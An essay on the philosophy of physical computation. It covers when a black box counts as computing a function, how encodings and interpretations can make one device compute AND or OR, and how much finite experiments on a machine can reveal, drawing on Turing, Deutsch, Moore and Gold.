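The person who falls into the black hole never sees the computer at work and knows only which program he chose and whether a signal came. The owner of a pocket calculator is in much the same position, since few people have looked inside one. A black box is a system where an observer can set the inputs and read the outputs, but nobody observes the inside. To say that such a box computes a function, we need a definition that refers only to inputs and outputs.

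### The input-output criterion

Functions pair abstract things such as numbers, and nobody can push a number into a box. The definition therefore needs two rules besides the box itself. The encoding, e, turns each argument x into a physical input e(x), for instance a setting of some switches. The box's physical evolution, P, leads from that input to a physical output P(e(x)). The decoding, d, turns the output into a value. By the input-output criterion, the box computes a function f if

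d(P(e(x))) = f(x) for every x in the domain of f,

where the domain is the set of arguments that f pairs with values.

Consider a box with two switches and a lamp that lights only when both switches are up. Let e turn 1 into a raised switch and 0 into a lowered one, and let d turn a lit lamp into 1 and a dark lamp into 0. The function AND gives 1 if both its arguments are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| x | Switches, e(x) | Lamp, P(e(x)) | Value, d(P(e(x))) | AND(x) |
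|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | down, down | dark | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | down, up | dark | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | up, down | dark | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | up, up | lit | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the box computes AND under this encoding and decoding. Under others, the same box would compute a different function.

P is the only part of the formula that describes the box, and it leaves two details to settle. The first is when to read the output. For the lamp, we could wait a second after setting the switches. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) describes a more general method, which is to choose a set of output states and take the first one the system reaches. The second detail is that the lamp never shines with exactly the same brightness twice. The decoding therefore treats every brightness above some threshold as lit, so many different physical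 outputs give the value 1.

The formula describes two ways to get from x to f(x). A mathematician can work out f(x) directly, or someone can encode x, let the box run and decode the result. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2014) compares this to testing a theory in physics. A physicist describes a system mathematically, calculates how the description should change, and compares the answer with a description of what the system did. But the physicist already has the system and needs a description of it, whereas someone who wants to compute starts with an abstract input x and has to find or build a physical thing to represent it. Horsman and colleagues remark that an experimentalist may struggle to produce a state that a theorist can write down.

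### The force of "every"

Suppose the lamp in the box has burnt out. It stays dark however the switches are set, which is the right response for AND in three of the four cases. But the box no longer computes AND; it computes the function that gives 0 for every pair of arguments. The two functions differ only when both switches are up.

The word "every" also covers inputs that nobody ever tries. Campbell and Yang make this explicit in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* Their criterion is that if the system were put into any of its possible input states, it would reliably end up in the matching output state. Suppose the owner of the lamp box never raises both switches. Whether the box computes AND still depends on whether the lamp would light if he did, and he cannot determine that from the answers he has seen.

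In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), David Deutsch argues that we trust calculators with sums nobody has done before because we believe the physical theory their designers used. Checking the results, he says, only compares one machine with another. This seems right for calculators, but the owner of a closed box does not know its design and so lacks that reason to trust it.

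Turing's definition requires a single machine for all the arguments, and the criterion likewise requires a single box with one encoding and one decoding. Otherwise we could read a dark lamp as 1 whenever we wanted the answer 1, and the box would count as computing any function. People who build computers choose the decoding before the machine runs. Wolpert and Korbel also imagine that humanity finds an alien computer with its instruction manual. The decoding is still fixed in advance in this case, because the manual contains it.

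### Deutsch's version

For Deutsch, a computing machine is any physical system that evolves on its own from an input state to an output state. Each of these states has a label. A user prepares the machine in the state with a given input label, waits, and measures the output. In a deterministic classical machine, the output label is a function of the input label, and the machine computes that function. Two such machines are "computationally equivalent" under given labellings if they compute the same function. For example, a pipe with two valves in series lets water through only when both are open. If open valves and flowing water are labelled 1, the pipe is computationally equivalent to the lamp box.

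He extends the idea to machines that do not compute functions because their results vary from run to run. Two such machines are equivalent if every possible experiment gives each result with the same probability on both. For example, two boxes that each light a lamp at random half the time are equivalent, even though on a given run one lamp may be lit while the other is dark.

A universal machine perfectly simulates a system S if some program makes it computationally equivalent to S under a given labelling. The program turns the machine into a "black box" functionally indistinguishable from S. For the lamp box, the program could be a four-line table. A universal machine running it might fill a room and contain nothing like a lamp, but a person who set its inputs and read its outputs through the labels would find no difference between it and the lamp box.

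Deutsch's physical principle is that a universal machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". These systems include any object one can experiment on. A machine that works in steps operates by finite means if only a finite part of it moves during any step, the motion depends only on the state of a finite part, and the rule for the motion can be stated finitely. The labellings must also be finitely stated, because an infinite list of labels could contain the answers to infinitely many questions, and the machine would not have to compute them.

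Deutsch intended the principle to replace Turing's claim about every function that people would "naturally" regard as computable. He proposed to count instead the functions that a real physical system can compute, which makes even arithmetic depend on physics. Calculators exist because the laws of physics happen to allow physical models of addition and multiplication. If the laws did not, Deutsch says, addition would be a non-computable function. This changes the meaning of "computable" considerably, since in Turing's sense addition is computable because a suitable table exists, whether or not anything in the universe could follow it.

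Deutsch regards the principle as empirical, though no single experiment could refute it, because the experimenter would have to show that none of the infinitely many programs simulates the system being tested. Deutsch compares the principle with the third law of thermodynamics, which says that no finite process can cool a system to absolute zero. No thermometer can distinguish absolute zero from a temperature very slightly above it, so physicists test the law indirectly, through the theories that obey it.

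### Conditions for a usable device

By the bare criterion, every deterministic physical system computes some function. Campbell and Yang take the solar system as an example. Its input is the masses, positions and velocities of the sun and planets at one time, and its output is the same quantities at a later time. The solar system would follow the laws of motion from any starting state, so it computes the function that those laws define.

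In *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* (2011), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini therefore added that a process counts as a computation only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the values of a function. He was trying to state the modest thesis, that Turing machines can compute whatever usable devices can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks his requirement into six conditions.

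Users must be able to read the inputs and outputs without error. The lamp box meets this requirement because anyone can tell a lit lamp from a dark one. If the output were the lamp's exact brightness, the box would fail, because two brightnesses can differ by less than any instrument can detect.

**The rule must be stated independently of the process.** Users must be able to say what they want to know before they run the device. The rule can be one that no Turing machine can follow, such as "give 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't", so this condition doesn't rule out hypercomputers in advance. It does rule out random devices such as the radioactive sample, whose digits are neither right nor wrong. *Should Computability Be Epistemic?* (Franchette 2015) gives the example of Quantis, a commercial generator that sends photons one at a time onto a half-transparent mirror and records one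 digit if the photon is reflected and the other if it passes through.

Franchette replies that we can define the generator's function in advance, as 1 with a probability of 50% and 0 with a probability of 50%. But a function pairs each argument with one value, and this definition gives only the odds. It doesn't assign a value to the number 100, for example. Two runs could differ in half their digits and both fit the definition.

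**Repeatability.** Users must be able to run the process again and get the same result. Franchette gives the example of a device that fails this condition because it uses up resources nobody could ever collect again, so it runs only once. Piccinini requires repeatability because only the people present could learn the result from such a device, and nobody could correct it if they wrote it down wrongly. Franchette replies that recording instruments would let other people learn the result later, and that using enough instruments would make a mistake unlikely. He has a point. Repetition helps users check an answer, but it is hard to see why a correct answer should not count as the result of a computation just because nobody can obtain it twice.

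**Settability** requires that users be able to choose the function's argument. The solar system fails this condition because nobody can move the planets to chosen positions. Piccinini also thought that random processes fail it, because a user who wants the *n*th digit can only wait for it. Franchette points out that computers often make users wait too. A program for the hundredth Fibonacci number may have to work through the earlier ones, since each number in the series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...) is the sum of the two before it. Turing's original machines are an even clearer case because they print all the values in order. Having to wait is therefore no objection to a random generator, though its lack of a rule is still an objection.

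Campbell and Yang raise a more basic doubt about settability. They imagine a laptop on a planet whose only intelligent inhabitants are ants too weak to press the keys. If something did press them, the laptop would respond just as it does on Earth, so it would be odd to say that it had lost the ability to compute because the ants can't use it. Piccinini's conditions suit the modest thesis, which is about usable devices, but whether a device is usable depends partly on its users.

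**Constructibility and reliability.** It must be physically possible to build the device, and it must not break down before it finishes. The accelerating Turing machine is not constructible. The relativistic computer has a reliability problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Tim Button's point that a machine that runs forever and needs unlimited matter will malfunction with probability 1. If the relativistic computer did work as described, it would satisfy d(P(e(x))) = f(x) for the halting function, and so compute that function by the input-output criterion, but it would still not be reliable.

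### What remains of Turing's definition

Turing's class of functions still applies under this criterion. Once we know which function a box computes, we can ask whether some Turing machine also produces all its values, and the answer doesn't depend on how the box works. AND, for example, is Turing-computable because a short table gives its four values. But the f in the formula can be any function, so the criterion by itself doesn't confine boxes to Turing-computable functions. The physical Church-Turing thesis concerns whether physical systems ever go beyond them.

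This definition leaves out the rule-governed steps, since P leads straight from input to output. Wolpert and Korbel note that such a definition makes no assumption about what the system does in between. The box could go through a million discrete steps, change continuously, or contain a clerk working with a pencil. Whether these different boxes perform the same computation is a separate question.

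The definition leaves out the steps mainly so that it applies to any material and any design. *Pondering computation in the real world* describes two machines that add binary digits. One is a half adder, an electrical circuit with two switches and two lamps. One lamp shows the carry, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the AND box is a half adder with the other lamp missing. In the other machine, marbles roll down over see-saws, and their final positions give the sum. People say that both machines compute addition, and they don't first look for a tape or a table of rules in the marble machine. Maley (2022) writes in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* that people have also built computers from gears, flowing liquid and Tinkertoys, and that these are computers just as literally as silicon ones are.

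The drawback of this generality is that the theory of computation does not determine which objects compute. Maley compares it to number theory. Someone who looks at a photograph of clouds may wonder whether the number of clouds is prime. Number theory provides a way to find out once the clouds have been counted, but no way to decide where one cloud ends and the next begins. Similarly, we can use the theory of computation to learn a great deal about a device that somebody has already identified as a computer, but not to identify one.

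For safety, some paper guillotines lower the blade only when the operator presses two buttons at once, one with each hand. If we read a pressed button and a falling blade as 1, the guillotine computes AND exactly as the lamp box does, but most people would call it a cutter with a safety catch, not a computer.

Philosophers have proposed extra conditions to exclude such cases. In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) requires a computing system to have the *function* of producing strings of symbols from other strings by a general rule, in the same sense that a heart has the function of pumping blood. He intends this condition to include calculators and exclude hurricanes and digestive systems. Maley requires the device to work on physical properties that represent something, through a mechanism sensitive only to those properties. He says that lifts, light switches and deadbolt locks behave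 like simple abstract machines but do not compute, because their states represent nothing.

Copeland proposed in 1996 that a system computes a function only if it meets the input-output criterion and also matches some specified architecture and algorithm. He thought that this would exclude the solar system, which has no registers or tape. Campbell and Yang reply that the solar system could match a simpler machine, a row of cells containing 0s and 1s. Each cell records whether, for example, the Earth lies within certain bands of space, and a list of rules turns each row into the next as the laws of motion require. This reply is not quite complete, because two slightly different positions of the Earth can produce the same row now and different rows a moment later, so no such list of rules can be right for every starting position. Adding cells makes these errors smaller but doesn't remove them.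 Even so, the example suggests that requiring a system to match *some* algorithm excludes less than one might expect.

Campbell and Yang would rather accept that the solar system computes. They admit that this conflicts with the everyday use of the word, but they want a notion of computation for a theory of the mind and see no reason for it to follow everyday use. Someone with only a closed box has a more practical reason to keep the input-output criterion, because setting switches and watching a lamp won't reveal what the box is for, what its states represent or which algorithm it follows.

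## Who decides what the box's inputs and outputs stand for?

The lamp box computes AND only if its owner, say Ann, reads a raised switch and a lit lamp as 1. Ben could instead read a lowered switch and a dark lamp as 1, and the wiring is consistent with both readings.

| Switches | Lamp | Ann's reading | Ben's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| down, down | dark | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| down, up | dark | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
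| up, down | dark | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| up, up | lit | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In Ben's column the value is 1 whenever at least one argument is 1, so for him the box computes OR. Each of them uses one encoding and one decoding for all four cases, as the input-output criterion requires. According to *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially this example in about 1950.

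Renaming can't produce every function. The lamp responds differently in only one of the four cases, so whatever names the owner gives to the positions of each switch and the states of the lamp, one row will have a different output from the other three. Exclusive or (XOR) gives 1 when exactly one argument is 1, which happens in two of the four rows, so no renaming yields it. Some functions stay the same when 0 and 1 are swapped throughout. NOT, for example, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and the swap leaves its table unchanged. Fresco and colleagues point out that any circuit built only from parts with this property also has it.

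States that stand for numbers can be renamed too. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, consider a system that adds its inputs. If each state that stood for *x* now stands for 2ˣ, the same system multiplies. Inputs of 2 and 3 become 4 and 8, and the output of 5 becomes 32, their product. Slide rules work this way. The user adds two lengths, but the scales are logarithmic, so the total length stands for the product.

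### Three voltage levels

Ann and Ben agree about which physical states count as the same, but Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a device that allows disagreement even about that. It has two input wires and an output wire, each carrying a low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) or high (7–10) voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To read the device as a logic gate, we have to group medium with either low or high.

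| Inputs, in either order | Output | Medium counts as 0 | Medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The device computes AND if medium counts as 0 and OR if medium counts as 1. High stands for 1 and low for 0 in both cases, so agreeing on what high and low stand for doesn't determine which function the device computes.

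Such devices combine into larger ones. For example, the AND/OR device can share its inputs with a second device whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The pair is a half adder if medium counts as 0, but if medium counts as 1, both devices compute OR and the pair doesn't add.

Even people who agree on which function a device computes can disagree about which digits went in and came out. Another of Shagrir's devices gives a low output if either input is low, a high output if both are high, and a medium output otherwise. It computes AND whether medium is grouped with low as 0 or with high as 1. But when both inputs and the output are medium, the result is 0, 0 → 0 under the first grouping and 1, 1 → 1 under the second.

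We still can't say whatever we like about a device. Fresco and colleagues stress that the physical table, which pairs voltages with voltages, is a scientific hypothesis that has to be tested by measurement. Ann and Ben disagree about whether the device computes AND or OR, but they make the same predictions about the lamp.

### Running any program you like

Wolpert and Korbel argue that some systems have infinitely many readings. Suppose a physical system behaves like a universal machine. For every program *p* and data *x*, it has a starting state that stands for the pair (*p*, *x*), and the first output state it then reaches stands for *p*'s output on *x*.

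For any program *p*′, we can read the system as computing whatever *p*′ computes. We encode each *x* as the starting state for (*p*′, *x*), ignore the starting states that contain other programs, and decode only the outputs that *p*′ can give. If *p*′ is a doubling program, we encode the argument 3 as the state for (doubling, 3), and the system reaches the state for 6. If *p*′ is a squaring program instead, the same system reaches the state for 9.

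The argument is sound but shows less than it may seem to. Ann and Ben interpret the same event in two ways, whereas getting doubles and getting squares from the universal system require starting it in different states. A laptop can run a chess program or a payroll program, and nobody thinks this makes it unclear which one is running. The difficulty arises when nobody knows which part of a system's state is the program and which is the data.

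Engineers don't face this difficulty with their own machines, because they choose the decoding first. Wolpert and Korbel call such machines *constructed computers*. In a *non-constructed computer*, such as a brain, an ant colony or a single cell, the scientist has to infer a decoding or impose one. One of their examples is the cellular automaton Rule 110, which is like the Game of Life but has only a single row of cells. Cook proved that it is universal with infinitely many cells, but the proof relies on an encoding that mathematicians chose and that isn't part of the automaton itself.

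Wolpert and Korbel admit that their distinction isn't sharp. If someone adjusts a turbulent flow to carry out a chosen computation, the flow is strictly a constructed computer, though nature supplied most of it. A closed box can also be a mixed case. Its builder may have had a decoding in mind, but an owner without the manual would have to work it out, as a biologist does with a cell.

### When the encoding does the work

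No renaming of the switch positions makes the lamp box compute XOR, but the input-output criterion also allows an encoding that sets each switch according to both digits. Let *e* raise both switches if the two digits differ and lower both if they are the same. The lamp then lights exactly when the digits differ, so the box satisfies *d*(*P*(*e*(*x*))) = XOR(*x*) in all four cases, although whoever sets the switches must work out XOR first.

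In the extreme case, the box leaves its input unchanged and the encoding *e* turns every *x* into *f*(*x*). By the bare criterion, the box then computes *f*, whatever *f* is. For example, if *e* raises an ordinary light switch when program *x* halts and lowers it when *x* never halts, the switch computes the halting function by this criterion. The same problem arises if the box returns *x* and the decoding *d* turns *x* into *f*(*x*). *Deviant Encodings and the Turing Definition of Computability* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2003) describes related tricks that let Turing machines themselves "solve" the halting problem, so the problem is not limited to physical devices.

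The problem with the halting encoding is that nobody can carry it out. Requiring the encoding to be fixed in advance doesn't help much, because the halting encoding is a definite rule that doesn't depend on what the box does. Requiring the same encoding for all inputs doesn't exclude it either, because it is a single rule for every program.

Wolpert and Korbel therefore suggest requiring that a Turing machine be able to do the encoding and the decoding each in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This limit is also practical, since a user who needs longer may never get a long input into the device. It excludes the light switch, because no Turing machine can carry out the halting encoding. It doesn't exclude the XOR trick, because comparing two digits takes almost no work. It also doesn't exclude a box that merely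 returns a sum somebody did beforehand. To exclude those, we could require the encoding to translate each digit separately.

The limit may also be too strict. If the function *f* can't be computed in polynomial time, Wolpert and Korbel think we might want an encoding as powerful as the function. They propose to allow any encoding *e* that reduces to *f*, which means that a quick calculation turns *x* into some argument *y*, and *e*(*x*) is *f*(*y*). But the quick calculation could leave *x* unchanged. Then *e*(*x*) is *f*(*x*), and a box that does nothing again counts as computing *f*.

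#### Is a computable encoding circular?

Turing machines work on strings of symbols, so to say that a function of numbers is computable, we need a notation that pairs numbers with strings. If the notation has to be computable, we seem to be defining computability in terms of itself. Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing's analysis against the challenge posed by such notations in *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability*.

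One solution is to require only that a machine be able to count in the notation. If the programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, a notation could give the even numerals, in order, to the programs that halt and the odd numerals to the rest. The last digit of a program's numeral would then show whether the program halts. But no machine could count in this notation. A machine that could turn the numeral for *n* into the numeral for *n* + 1 could solve the halting problem by starting from the numeral for 0, counting up to any program, and checking the last digit. The requirement isn't circular, because turning one numeral into the next is a task on strings, and Turing's definition covers such tasks without any notation for numbers. Boker and Dershowitz report a more general result that as long as the mapping between numbers and other objects preserves their structure, the choice of mapping doesn't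 affect which functions count as computable.

The worry is even smaller for a closed box, because the encoding turns a numeral on paper into a list of switch settings. Both are strings, so Turing's definition applies to the encoding directly. Requiring the encoding and decoding to be computable also doesn't restrict *P*. If a box then answered halting questions, the extra power would have to come from the box.

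It also follows that Ann and Ben can't disagree about whether the box stays within Turing's limits. Ben's function is *s*(*f*(*r*(*x*))), where *f* is Ann's function, *r* swaps 0 and 1 in the input, and *s* swaps them in the output. (To get OR, swap both input digits, take AND, and swap the result.) If *f*, *r* and *s* are all computable, so is Ben's function.

### A user with a tested theory

Requiring the encoding to be computable doesn't settle whether the box computes AND or OR. Horsman and colleagues leave that choice to whatever uses the device, so the box computes AND when Ann uses it and OR when Ben does. They say a system can serve as a computer only if it meets four requirements: people have tested a theory of the device and trust it, there is a way to encode and decode, the device has at least one basic operation that turns inputs into outputs, and the physical process leads to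 the same result as the abstract calculation. Something must also do the encoding and decoding, and they call it a *computational entity*.

The entity that encodes the problem and decodes the result need not be human or conscious. A computer that used a pocket calculator to check its sums would qualify. Human computers who each did one small, repetitive part of a large calculation would not, because they had no part in the encoding or decoding.

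Horsman and colleagues argue that without such an entity, nothing distinguishes a computation from any other physical process, and "everything computes" becomes trivially true. They expect the objection that this makes computation subjective, and they answer it well. Whether a student is entering sums into a calculator and reading off the answers is a question of fact, and an observer can test a hypothesis about it. If a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program for solving a differential equation, we have no reason to think the cat is solving the equation, because cats can't do the encoding. The same reasoning rules out the light switch, since no known user can sort programs by whether they halt.

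But the account has the awkward consequence that whether a machine computed anything last night can depend on whether somebody reads the printout this morning. Horsman and colleagues say that if the user disappears before the decoding, the machine is not computing, even though its physical evolution is exactly the same. They compare a computer without a user to Egyptian hieroglyphs before anyone deciphered them, which communicated only potentially. The owner of a closed box also has no tested theory of it, no matter how many correct answers it has given.

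### Content or causes?

Nobody chose an encoding for the brain. This is one reason many philosophers of mind prefer the semantic account, in which a system computes only if its states represent something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jerry Fodor's slogan for it, "no computation without representation".

Shagrir supports this account with a three-level device that has the structure of an AND gate and an OR gate at once. Which structure matters depends on the device's task, so something must select one. The voltages can't do this, because they are the same however they are grouped. Shagrir argues that what the states represent selects the structure. Suppose the device is a sensor whose low output represents apples. If medium and high outputs both represent oranges, it computes OR. If medium also represents apples, it computes AND.

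The computation depends only on which inputs and outputs count as the same and which count as different. Replacing apples and oranges with green and red wouldn't change it. By this standard, Ann and Ben disagree about less than they might think, because swapping the meanings of up and down keeps the same things grouped together.

Piccinini agrees that something outside the device has to select the structure, but denies that this has to be content. If the output drives an arm, and only a high voltage moves the arm, the device computes AND, and we needn't ask what the voltages mean. Shagrir replies that a closer look might show a medium voltage moving the arm slightly. We would then have to decide whether a slight movement counts as movement, which is the original problem. We could look further from the device, at whether the arm reaches an apple, but perhaps a slight movement is enough to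 reach small apples.

This is a strong reply, but it threatens Shagrir's own account too. Something must make a medium output represent oranges. If the answer is that oranges cause medium outputs, we can ask again how to group the causes. Fresco and colleagues note that the semantic account presupposes a theory of representation, and that the nature of representation is itself a difficult and disputed problem. Shagrir does not think he has to solve it. He says that even if someone explains content in purely causal terms, content will still determine the computation.

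Shagrir's better argument is about explanation. If medium and high outputs represent oranges but only a high output moves the arm, anyone who wants to know how the device sorts fruit needs the OR structure. The AND structure doesn't help, even though it correctly describes what the arm does. Shagrir adds that vision scientists explain edge detection in the same way, by saying which function the visual system computes.

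The philosopher Frances Egan gives content a much smaller role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that the mathematical objects and functions a theory assigns to a system's states determine what those states compute, regardless of what they represent in the world. In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she writes that the same state could have had a different content or none.

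Egan and Shagrir have argued about a system with two touch sensors and an arm, which Shagrir describes in his commentary *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. In one setting the system receives high voltages, and stimulating either sensor moves the arm. In the other it receives low voltages, and the arm moves only if both sensors are stimulated. Shagrir says that what the voltages represent makes the system an OR gate in the first setting and an AND gate in the second. Egan answers in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that all the relevant facts are causal. Once we know how the system responds to each voltage and which voltages it receives, what the voltages represent determines nothing further. She calls talk of representation a "gloss" on these facts. She is right that the causal facts predict every movement of the arm, but some of them are facts about the sensors and the arm, so they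 don't help someone who has only the box between them.

A more general objection to the semantic account is that the theory of computation never mentions representation. Turing's 010101 machine follows its table whether or not anyone takes its figures to stand for 1/3. Shagrir accepts that a system can match an abstract machine without representing anything, but he denies that matching one is enough for the system to compute.

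Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo both favour the mechanistic account, on which computing depends on how a system's parts are organised. Both decline to choose between AND and OR. For Dewhurst, the physical table gives the whole computation, and AND and OR are names that people add. One advantage of this view is that the box's computation doesn't depend on who uses it. Another is that no information is lost, since anyone with the table can work out both readings.

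The drawback is that very few devices compute the same thing. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would compute different functions, as would two electrical gates if one ran at 0–10 volts and the other at 50–100 volts. Coelho Mollo avoids this by replacing the voltages with neutral labels, A, B and C, so that any device with the same pattern of responses counts as the same. But a device with two levels still never matches one with three. Shagrir imagines a factory whose sensors all do the same job in the same way. Some of them are then found to have an extra level. He thinks we would still say that they all compute the same thing. Coelho Mollo accepts that they don't, because a device with three levels can do more. Dewhurst concedes that, taken to its extreme, his view might make no two systems equivalent, and calls this "a serious issue".

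Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, look instead to the functions a system serves in its wider surroundings, but only where these are needed to settle the matter. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf don't think the indeterminacy needs to be removed. A scientist who finds that a group of neurons computes "either AND or OR" can already predict what the neurons will do. To say which of the two explains an animal's behaviour, the scientist has to study something else, such as neighbouring neurons. The owner of a closed box may have nothing else to study, but can always state the reading along with the function. "AND, with up and lit as 1" and "OR, with down and dark as 1" are both true of the lamp box.

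## How much can a finite number of answers reveal about a box?

Even after its owner has fixed how to interpret a box's output, the box can have given only finitely many answers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing describes a small program he had set up on the computer at Manchester. It used only 1000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these answers to predict its answer to an untried number.

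There are 10¹⁶ sixteen-figure numbers, including those that begin with zeros. At two seconds each, trying them all would take about 630 million years. Turing suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time for such an investigation. That is enough for about 16 billion replies, covering fewer than two inputs in every million, so anyone who wanted the rest would have to work out the rule.

Turing was answering the argument that people can't be machines because nobody can write down rules for what a person should do in every situation. For example, a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one doesn't help when a fault shows both. Turing replied that this argument confuses rules of conduct, which a person consciously follows, with laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A machine needs only laws of behaviour, and we can never search long enough to be sure there are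 none. The Manchester program is his example of a search that fails even though the laws certainly exist. It is a good example, but he offered it as a challenge and gave no proof that nobody could meet it.

### What the record leaves open

Suppose a box has answered the arguments x₁, ..., xₖ with the values y₁, ..., yₖ. For each whole number c, let f_c be the function that gives the recorded value for each recorded argument and c for every other argument. Each f_c is Turing-computable, because a machine can look up its argument in a table of the k recorded answers and print c if the argument isn't there. Each choice of c gives a different function, so infinitely many computable functions agree with any finite record.

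The rivals need not look like look-up tables. If a box has answered 1, 2 and 3 with 2, 4 and 6, it may be doubling, but the function

2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

fits equally well for every c. With c = 1, the answer to 4 is 14. Trying 4 and getting 8 eliminates every formula in this family except doubling, but multiplying the last term by (x − 4) produces a new family that fits all four answers. (Some functions that no Turing machine computes also fit, though they raise a separate question.)

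If a box has only finitely many inputs, its owner can try them all. Even if someone had tested every input but one on Turing's box, there would still be 10¹⁶ possible replies to the last input, each giving a different function.

Although the lamp box has only four inputs, four trials are enough only if the box has no memory. A box with a hidden counter that cuts off the lamp after the thousandth use would give the same four answers. To rule this out, the owner has to assume something about the inside of the box. He could assume that earlier inputs have no effect or, more cautiously, that they affect the box only by changing which of a limited number of states it is in.

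### A known limit on the number of states

Turing's 1950 paper describes a simple machine of this kind. A wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, and a lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. An observer can see only the lamp, so when it is dark he can't tell which of the other two positions the wheel is in. If he releases the lever for one second and the lamp lights, he knows the wheel was in the position just before the lit one.

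The wheel is a finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and without a Turing machine's unlimited tape. The American mathematician Edward Moore studied experiments on such machines in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His experimenter feeds in symbols one at a time and reads the outputs but cannot look inside the machine.

Moore proved that no experiment singles out a machine among all possible machines. For any experiment on any machine, another machine would have given the same outputs but would respond differently to some longer series of inputs. One way to construct such a machine is to add a counter that changes the original's behavior after the experiment ends. For example, if someone watches the wheel for a minute, a machine that imitates it for sixty clicks and then leaves the lamp dark forever would have looked the same.

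The counter needs extra states, so an experimenter who knows a limit on the number of states can rule out such impostors. Moore considered machines with n states, m input symbols and p output symbols. He assumed that every state can be reached from every other, since otherwise one wrong input could shut off part of the machine for good. He also assumed that no two states respond alike to everything that follows. (A wheel with six positions and a lamp that lights in the third and sixth behaves exactly like Turing's wheel, and no experiment could separate the two.) Under these conditions, an experiment of at most

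n^(nm + 2) pⁿ / n!

symbols is enough to identify the machine. Most of this formula just counts machines. There are n^(nm) ways to fill in the table of next states and pⁿ ways to assign outputs, and dividing by n! removes tables that differ only in the names of the states. The remaining factor allows n² symbols for each machine on the list.

For Turing's wheel, with three states, two positions of the lever and two of the lamp, the limit is 8748 symbols. For ten states it is about 2.8 × 10¹⁸, which at one symbol a second would take nearly 90 billion years. Turing estimated that the Manchester computer had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ states.

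Moore's bound is an upper limit, but his combination-lock example shows that some machines do take that kind of effort. Suppose a lock has a six-digit combination, with ten choices for each digit. Each correct digit moves the lock to the next of its seven states, each wrong digit sends it back to the start, and it opens only in the last state. Someone without the combination may have to try all million possibilities. Until the lock opens, it gives the same answers as a lock that never opens. Adding a digit to the combination adds only one state but multiplies the number of combinations to try by ten.

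Moore also found that an experimenter who knows a machine's whole table may still be unable to discover what state it started in. His example has four states:

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

For any two of these states, some input distinguishes them. But if an experimenter begins with 1, A and B both go to C, and no later input can show which of them the machine started in. If he begins with 0, he can no longer distinguish A from C, for the same reason. With two copies of the machine in the same state, he could try one input on each, but with a single box, the first input destroys information he may need. Moore compared this with the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics.

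### Guessing without confirmation

If the owner doesn't know any limit on the number of states, he can still hope that his guesses will be right in the long run. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold defined this idea precisely in the 1960s and called it identification in the limit. In *Language Identification in the Limit*, Shafer (2021) introduces it with a game. A teacher has a set of numbers in mind and reveals its members one by one, and the learner guesses the set after each. When the teacher reveals 6, the learner guesses the set containing only 6. After 18, he guesses the multiples of 6, and he keeps that guess after 60. Then the teacher reveals 14, and he switches to the even numbers. Nobody tells him whether he is right. He succeeds if from some point on his guess is correct and never changes.

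Shafer points out that the same definition covers functions. The learner, like someone who keeps testing a box forever, then receives pairs of an argument and its value, such as (3, 6), in an order that eventually includes every argument.

A learner can eventually settle on the box's function by listing possible functions and always guessing the first one that fits the record so far. Suppose the box's function first appears seventeenth on the list. Each of the sixteen functions before it gives a wrong value for some argument, and sooner or later the learner tests that argument. Once he has ruled out all sixteen, he guesses the seventeenth forever. The method requires that a machine be able to work out the value of every function on the list for every argument. Finite automata meet this requirement, and they can be listed in order of size. So a learner who can keep restarting the box and trying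 longer series of inputs will eventually identify any finite automaton, however many states it has. But he won't know when he has done so, because as far as he can tell, the next answer might contradict his guess.

No mechanical learner can eventually settle on a correct guess for every Turing-computable function. Suppose some learner M could do so for every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. Any finite stretch of a sequence can be continued with 0s forever or with 1s forever. M's current guess can't be right for both, so M must eventually change its guess on at least one of them. We can run M on both continuations side by side until it changes its guess on one, keep the digits up to that point, and repeat. This procedure is mechanical, so the resulting sequence is computable, but M changes its guess infinitely often on it and never settles. A mechanical learner therefore needs some restriction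 on the possibilities, even with unlimited time.

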